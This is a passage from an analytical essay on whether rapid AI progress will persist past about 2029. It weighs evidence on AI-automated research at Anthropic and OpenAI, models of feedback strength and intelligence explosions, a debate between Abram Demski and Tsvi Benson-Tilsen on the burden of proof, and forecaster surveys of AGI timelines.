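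Erdil doubts that the workarounds would be enough. He thinks many of the most important innovations take large experiments to discover and work only at large scale, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also suggest. He also expects a shortage of real-world data, which AI researchers inside a data centre can't produce by thinking harder. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure this by randomly varying how many researchers and how much compute each team gets.

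Training time is another limit, because a new model can take months to train and the AI researchers don't improve until it is ready. Forethought replies that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable. But Forethought's later paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), finds that runaway growth is harder to reach than economic models had suggested, and that the time each cycle of AI improvement takes is pivotal.

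Forethought concludes that a software-only explosion is at least "decently likely" once AI can do all AI research, if people don't prevent it. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubled. He called his arguments "not very strong". The two forecasts are closer than they look, because Forethought assumes full automation, while Erdil includes the chance that it won't arrive within the decade.

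Neither forecast settles whether AI could offset a slowdown, because offsetting one would take a much smaller boost than causing an explosion. Erdil was bolder on this point, since he did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right about Anthropic, the acceleration came earlier.

### What AI companies report

The most detailed measure of automated research is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how people and AI did the work, and separate Claude models rated how far AI had automated it. On their rating scale, AI "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction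 while a person supervises.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

The 26% is also a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If each share of the work takes the same share of people's time, removing 26% of it would raise output to only 1.35 times its original level. If the tasks on which Claude collaborates also took half as long, output would be about 2.4 times its original level.

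Staff surveys give similarly uncertain results. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-reported, and people judge such gains badly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like these. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

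METR's own estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is better evidence, because outsiders made it with access to internal data and staff. Zvi adds that METR attributes most of the increase to research done by AI and found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether the boost would last through a chip shortage.

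Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he writes that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also notes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

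OpenAI makes similar claims. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Even at October's success rate of 35%, agents would have finished fewer than one in five such tasks without help.

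An independent test found a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished pieces of research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard on work that competes with their own, but the results suggest that AI can now carry out experiments better than it can turn them into worthwhile research.

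AI's research judgment may be improving too. In tests that Anthropic published, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch's index to estimate whether AI progress could sustain itself. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so r is 1. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. Tripling it again requires tripling research effort, so for progress to sustain itself, each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

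They then compare this with what Anthropic's staff report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, each point has raised it by about 9%. At that rate, seven more points would multiply research effort by 1.8 or 1.9, but it needs to triple. The strength of the feedback is therefore a little under 0.6, close to the third row of the earlier table.

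This result depends heavily on uncertain inputs:

- Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point, or a strength of about 0.3.
- One estimate they cite puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough.
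- Research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If so, each unit of effort is achieving less than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to be rising. A one-point gain helps researchers more when the model can run experiments than when it can only complete lines of code.

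The doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't show whether the feedback has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how improvements pass from one generation of AI to the next. In that model, a system can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. Growing budgets and a backlog of tasks that are easy for AI could produce a doubling that later fades.

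### How large a boost would be enough

Rapid AI progress doesn't have to be self-sustaining to continue. Nesov projects that growth in training compute will fall from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold per year after 2028. This table shows how much AI would then have to speed up algorithmic progress to make up for the slower growth in compute.

| Algorithmic progress without the extra help from AI | Boost needed to keep two thirds of the old overall rate | Boost needed to restore the old rate |
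|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year, as before | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
| Half the old rate, because experiments lack compute | 2.3 times | 3.7 times |

METR's estimate implies a boost of roughly the size needed to offset a slowdown. Algorithms supplied a little under half of the old growth in effective compute. If the overall pace at Anthropic doubled and AI's research caused at least half of the increase, algorithmic progress there became at least twice as fast. If the overall pace rose only 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, algorithmic progress became about 1.3 times as fast by the same reasoning. A twofold boost would restore the old rate in the first row but fall slightly short of persistence in the second. A 1.3-fold boost would be enough for persistence only in the first row.

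Anthropic achieved its boost while its computing power was growing quickly, and METR measured it mainly on well-specified tasks. For rapid progress to continue beyond about 2029, a boost of this size would have to spread to all frontier developers and continue after chips became scarce.

AI research by AI could also end in a drop-off. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to test while the rest stays the same. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for one to zero, total efficiency would only double, and progress would then depend on the other. For example, AI might perfect the code that runs on the chips but fail to invent a better way of learning.

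If AI had doubled the rate of progress, the rate would fall by half when that boost ended, which is too small a fall to count as a drop-off. For a drop-off, the boost would have to have tripled the rate, or growth in compute would have to slow at about the same time. In August 2025, experts in a METR study gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

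A spurt could also be limited to research and other work that can be checked. Cunningham and colleagues think any acceleration is more likely to come first in these areas than in the broader abilities that most jobs need. The gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work would then widen.

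## How the premises combine, and where the burden of proof lies

Whether rapid AI progress lasts depends on how its causes combine as well as on how strong each one is. Suppose progress has four causes, and each independently has an 80% chance of lasting three years. If progress needs all four, it has a 41% chance of staying fast for that long. If any one is enough, it has a 99.8% chance. So two people can agree about every cause and still disagree about the outcome. Many people in this position ask the other side to prove its case, but the assumption that progress needs every cause and the assumption that one is enough are both claims about the future, and both need support.

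### What would make one assumption less reasonable

An assumption is unreasonable when people hold it with more confidence than its premises support. A forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance hasn't made a mistake if it rains.

The persistence and drop-off assumptions could both be wrong, since progress could also slow gradually or accelerate. An argument for a drop-off therefore has to do more than rebut persistence. It has to show that progress will fall sharply and that the fall will have a particular cause. Suppose, for illustration, that progress has a 50% chance of slowing over the next few years, that a quarter of such slowdowns would be sharp, and that half of the sharp ones would happen because researchers ran out of problems they could solve quickly. The drop-off assumption would then have about a 6% chance of being right, because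 each extra condition makes it less likely. Persistence has conditions too, since the rate of progress must stay within a band for three years.

### Why would progress stop now?

One view is that the sceptic has to explain what will change. Companies are still buying chips and hiring researchers, and their methods still bring gains. We can ask why this should end by 2028 without believing that it will last forever. Scott Alexander demands such an explanation from people who respond to every AI chart by calling the curve a sigmoid, meaning that it will level off.

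Abram Demski argued along these lines in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Abram noted that GPT-1 wrote roughly like a child in elementary school, GPT-3 like a high-school student and GPT-4 like an undergraduate. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Tsvi replied that it would be no coincidence, because language models learn from text that people wrote. Abram agreed that this defeated his argument as he had stated it.

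He then made a better argument by working out the limit of each training method. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people can write in large quantities. A model that learns from human ratings can at best match people's ability to tell good answers from bad ones, which is a higher standard. Training on checkable tasks raises the limit again, to whatever a program can test, which may be far above human ability. Developers had changed methods twice in about two years, and each change had raised the limit.

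Another participant objected that even if Abram could answer every known weakness of language models, Abram should still expect unknown ones. Abram replied that researchers can try again as often as they like. This is a better reason to expect eventual success than rapid progress, because every retry takes time.

### Why would its causes last?

The opposing view is that whoever extends a trend has to show that its causes will continue. Tsvi thought that people who expect AGI soon were relying on an unstated premise when they inferred from AI's success at more and more tasks that it would soon succeed at truly new ones.

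Abram compared AI to water rising exponentially behind a dam. The water had been under an inch deep for a long time and was now several feet deep, so he thought it reasonable to worry that it would soon overflow. Tsvi agreed that the rise was alarming, but added a second dam upstream, which someone had opened first a little and then completely. Opening that dam stood for the use of human text, which companies had by then largely exploited. If this one-time release caused the rise, the rise is weak evidence about what will happen next year.

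This is a good argument for a drop-off because it gives a cause of the rapid progress and a reason that cause must run out. It has been weaker since 2025, because much of the progress since then has come from training on tasks instead of on more text. But checkable tasks could be another stored-up resource that will run out, one that was still being opened up in 2026. Abram himself replied that models that had absorbed all published research might open up the next such resource by helping people combine and test its ideas.

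Tsvi also argued that people were right to conclude that language models were more general than expected, but that they should also have concluded that writing fluent text requires less general intelligence than they had thought.

He still expected AI to keep progressing through new ideas. In another of his analogies, the number of horses pulling a carriage keeps doubling. That doesn't mean horses will soon pull a skyscraper, but vehicles did keep getting more powerful once people invented engines. He doubted only that current ideas would lead to AGI, by which he meant AI that can form new concepts for itself as people do. He put the chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would produce it by 2030 below 4%. Someone could accept all of this and still expect time horizons to double every four months until 2029.

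### Where the burden falls

The burden of proof grows with the confidence of the forecast. Tsvi said he would disagree with someone who gave AGI by 2030 a 15% chance, but would not find the number strange. He thought that 60%, Abram's figure at one point in the debate, required evidence that the main ideas were already in place. Without that evidence, he would spread the probability over a long period, because nobody knows how many ideas are missing.

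The same reasoning counts against a confident prediction that progress will drop off after a few years. A forecaster who doesn't know how many solvable problems remain can't know that researchers will finish them in 2028, and so should spread probability over a wide range of dates for the end of rapid progress.

The burden of proof also depends on the period being forecast. Over the next year or two, the causes of progress are mostly visible, since companies have already ordered the chips and started building the data centres, so a sceptic has to explain what will interrupt that progress. Beyond about 2029, spending and chip production are likely to grow more slowly, and anyone who projects the old pace has to explain what else will sustain it.

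Either side can meet its burden by naming a result that would prove it wrong. One commenter who doubted that AGI was near said that time horizons of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind. METR's time horizons have since passed that range, but by the rough estimate made earlier, time horizons on real work at OpenAI are still well short of it. The same commenter pointed out that no language model had finished a Pokémon game without people adjusting the model's software along the way. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Fable 5 has since finished one in 50 hours, around human level, using only the images on the screen.

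Tsvi predicted that for the next few years language models would probably not do insightful science by themselves, invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, or match 2025 models while training on 300 times less data. 80,000 Hours reports that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026. OpenAI says that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Even if all the results are correct, his prediction could still hold, because solving a problem is different from inventing a concept that other mathematicians use.

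### Four drivers, and how they add up

Abram and Tsvi also disagreed about how the premises combine. Tsvi thought a short forecast required both that AI was already close to general intelligence and that companies were working on the missing ideas. Abram thought either of two routes would be enough. One or two new training methods might produce AI that greatly speeds up research, or larger training runs might do so by themselves before the money ran out around 2028. If two independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being met, the overall chance is 25% when both are necessary and 75% when either is enough. Abram wasn't sure that either route would work, and by the end of the debate he had lowered his estimate for such an explosion of progress before 2030 from 50% to about 30%.

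The same arithmetic applies to the four drivers of progress that 80,000 Hours lists: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better agents. Suppose each has an 80% chance of lasting three years, independently of the others. The chance that all four last is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

Neither rule matches the definitions of persistence and drop-off. If the drivers multiply each other's effects on ability, their contributions to the growth rate add up. If each of four drivers supplies a quarter of the recent rate, losing one leaves 75%, which still counts as persistence. Losing two leaves half, which is a gradual slowdown, and losing three leaves a quarter, which is low enough for a drop-off if the fall happens within a year.

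The drivers are not independent either, because they all need money, chips and researchers. Suppose this shared supply has a 90% chance of holding up, and all four drivers fail if it does not. For each driver's overall chance of lasting to stay at 80%, its chance must be about 89% when the supply holds up. The last column shows the extreme case, in which the drivers either all last or all fail.

| Drivers that last three years | Independent | Partly shared supply | Always together |
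|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 41% | 56% | 80% |
| At least one | 99.8% | 90% | 80% |
| At least three (persistence) | 82% | 84% | 80% |
| Exactly two (gradual slowdown) | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| One or none (a fall large enough for a drop-off) | 3% | 10% | 20% |

Shared dependence among the drivers moves the first two rows towards 80%, because four drivers that always fail together act as one. It barely changes the chance of persistence under the three-out-of-four rule, but it makes a very large fall several times more likely, because the drivers tend to fail at the same time.

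The last row overstates the risk of a drop-off, because a shortage of money or chips would normally weaken the drivers over several years. Only a sudden failure of the shared supply, such as from a war or a financial crash, would weaken them within twelve months.

The result also depends on how evenly the drivers contribute. Suppose reinforcement learning supplies 70% of the recent rate and the other three drivers supply 10% each. If reinforcement learning stops contributing, at most 30% of the rate remains, which is below the threshold for a drop-off. If it continues, at least 70% remains, which is enough for persistence. So persistence has an 80% chance, and a fall large enough to count as a drop-off has a 20% chance, even if the drivers are independent.

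The 80% is a guess. If each of four equal, independent drivers had only a 60% chance of lasting, the chance that rapid progress persists would be 48%, and the chance of a fall large enough to count as a drop-off would be 18%.

### Which structure fits AI

The drivers of AI progress can partly replace each other. 80,000 Hours says that pretraining growth has slowed somewhat because developers found better uses for their computing power. Measured progress sped up over the same period, so it did not depend on every driver growing as fast as before.

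But no driver could have done this alone. Before 2023, reinforcement learning did not seem to work for long chains of reasoning. Models made so many mistakes that they rarely reached a right answer, which left developers with little to reward. Pretraining first had to produce a good enough model. Agents depend on models that reason reliably. Developers can let one driver lag for a year or two, but each driver eventually needs progress in the others.

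80,000 Hours also expects at least one new driver by 2030. A new driver would improve the odds in the table, which account only for the loss of existing ones. However, 80,000 Hours expects researchers to keep finding new drivers only as long as computing power and research talent keep growing, and the existing drivers depend on the same growth. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, and it can't repeat that growth many times.

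The three-out-of-four rule with a partly shared supply therefore fits AI better than either extreme. It is less clear how much of the recent rate of progress comes from reinforcement learning. If most of it does, the example with unequal drivers fits better, and the case for a drop-off is stronger. But bigger pretraining runs seem to explain much of the jump in ability with Claude Mythos, which suggests that reinforcement learning does not account for nearly all of the recent gains.

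### Undoing the surprises

Forecasters can also test their forecasts against their own past beliefs. In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, porby suggests starting from your present forecast and undoing the changes that recent surprises should have caused. If you would never have held the resulting forecast, your present one is suspect.

In 2008, porby's median date for AGI would have been about 2080 or 2090. It moved to about 2050 after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and to about 2030 after GPT-3 and the advances of 2022. Someone who was equally surprised by this progress and still says 2080 must once have expected AGI far later. Someone could instead have seen the progress coming and still think AGI is distant, but porby had never heard of such a person. He suspected that most people with late dates had not kept track of their forecasts and had settled on a number that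 didn't sound crazy.

The same test works for the claim that rapid progress will last until the end of 2029. Suppose the surprises between 2022 and mid-2025 were four times as likely if that claim is true as if it is false, and that the same goes for the surprises since then. Each set of surprises should have multiplied a person's odds by four, so removing the effect of one set means dividing the odds by four. For example, a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and dividing by four gives 1 to 16, or about 6%.

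| Chance given in late 2026 | Implied chance in mid-2025 | Implied chance in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (a sceptic) | 6% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 90% (a believer) | 69% | 36% |

A sceptic who now sees a 20% chance that rapid progress will continue until 2030 should have been almost certain in 2022 that it would not. If she also said 20% then, she has either learned nothing from the surprises since or found disappointments that cancel them out. Someone who said 90% in 2022 should now be above 99%. If he still says 90%, he also needs disappointments to justify it, such as the fact that 80% time horizons on real work hardly grew in 2026.

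The test has a serious weakness when applied to the drop-off assumption. Someone who expected a few very fast years on checkable tasks, followed by a sharp fall, should not have been surprised by the steep rise in FrontierMath scores. That rise is what we would expect under both assumptions, so it should not change the odds between them. The test can count against people who expected slow progress all along, but not against a forecaster whose predicted fall is still in the future. Tsvi's point about fluent text weakens the test further, because a surprising result may show that a task was easier than people thought.

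It is also hard to judge which prior beliefs are too extreme. Porby gives the example of someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment between now and the end of time. Though it sounds modest, this belief implies that AGI has practically no chance of arriving in the next thousand years, and no realistic evidence could raise that chance much.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to future evidence. A sceptic who expects the next models to raise her confidence in persistence should raise it now. A consistent forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that her confidence in something will later double. Suppose she gives persistence a 20% chance but thinks it 60% likely that next year's models will raise her to 40%. Even if her confidence fell to zero in every other case, it would average 24%, so she should already be at 24% or more.

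Carlsmith also argues, contrary to a common view, that forecasters can sometimes reasonably predict the direction in which their beliefs will move. Someone who gives persistence an 80% chance will probably become more confident with each year of fast progress, but this is balanced by a small chance of becoming much less confident. So a run of changes in one direction doesn't by itself show that the earlier belief was unreasonable.

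### What forecasters expect

Current forecasts differ by more than 20 years, partly because they define AGI differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) is the Forecasting Research Institute's latest survey of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on a model of how AI speeds up AI research.

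| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Median or range |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | AI does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general AI": one system passes several tests of language, mathematics and game-playing | August 2028 |
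| Metaculus, July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters | "First general AI system": harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, as 80,000 Hours reported in October 2026 | AI automates coding | around 2027 to 2030 |
| The same | AI does better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks | one to three years after that |

The institute's experts also gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Combining this with their median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is even more cautious than the date alone implies. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

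We can infer little about the rate of progress from these dates, because a date also depends on how far away AGI is. Suppose progress comes in equal steps, currently three a year. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2050 might think it is 72 steps away and the pace will never change. Another might think it is 24 steps away and the pace will immediately drop to one step a year. A third might think it is about 17 steps away and the pace will halve every four years. All three would give the same date in a survey, but only the second expects a drop-off.

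An early date is no better as evidence that rapid progress will continue. If "weakly general AI" is only a few steps away, it could arrive in 2028 or soon after even if progress has already dropped off.

Some forecasts address the rate of progress. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, and 80,000 Hours reports that the project expects growth in computing power to slow gradually. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

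80,000 Hours very roughly estimates a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives within a few years, a 30% chance that progress starts to slow around 2029 but such AI still arrives before 2036, and a 30% chance of something else, including a much longer wait. It warns that each number could easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. It also expects the yearly chance of reaching AGI to fall substantially if AI cannot contribute to AI research by about 2028 to 2032.

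That yearly chance can fall by more than the rate of progress does. Abram expected his estimate of the yearly chance of superintelligence, AI that does almost everything better than people, to plummet after 2030, partly because investment could not keep growing and so progress would slow. He also thought another five years without superintelligence would be evidence that current methods can't produce it. His estimate could therefore fall by two thirds even if the rate of progress only halved.

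None of these forecasts gives a probability that the rate will fall by two thirds within a year. A survey could provide one by asking the same people how long a task AI will be able to complete at the end of each of the next four years, and how likely it is that growth in any of those years will be a third or less of the previous year's growth.
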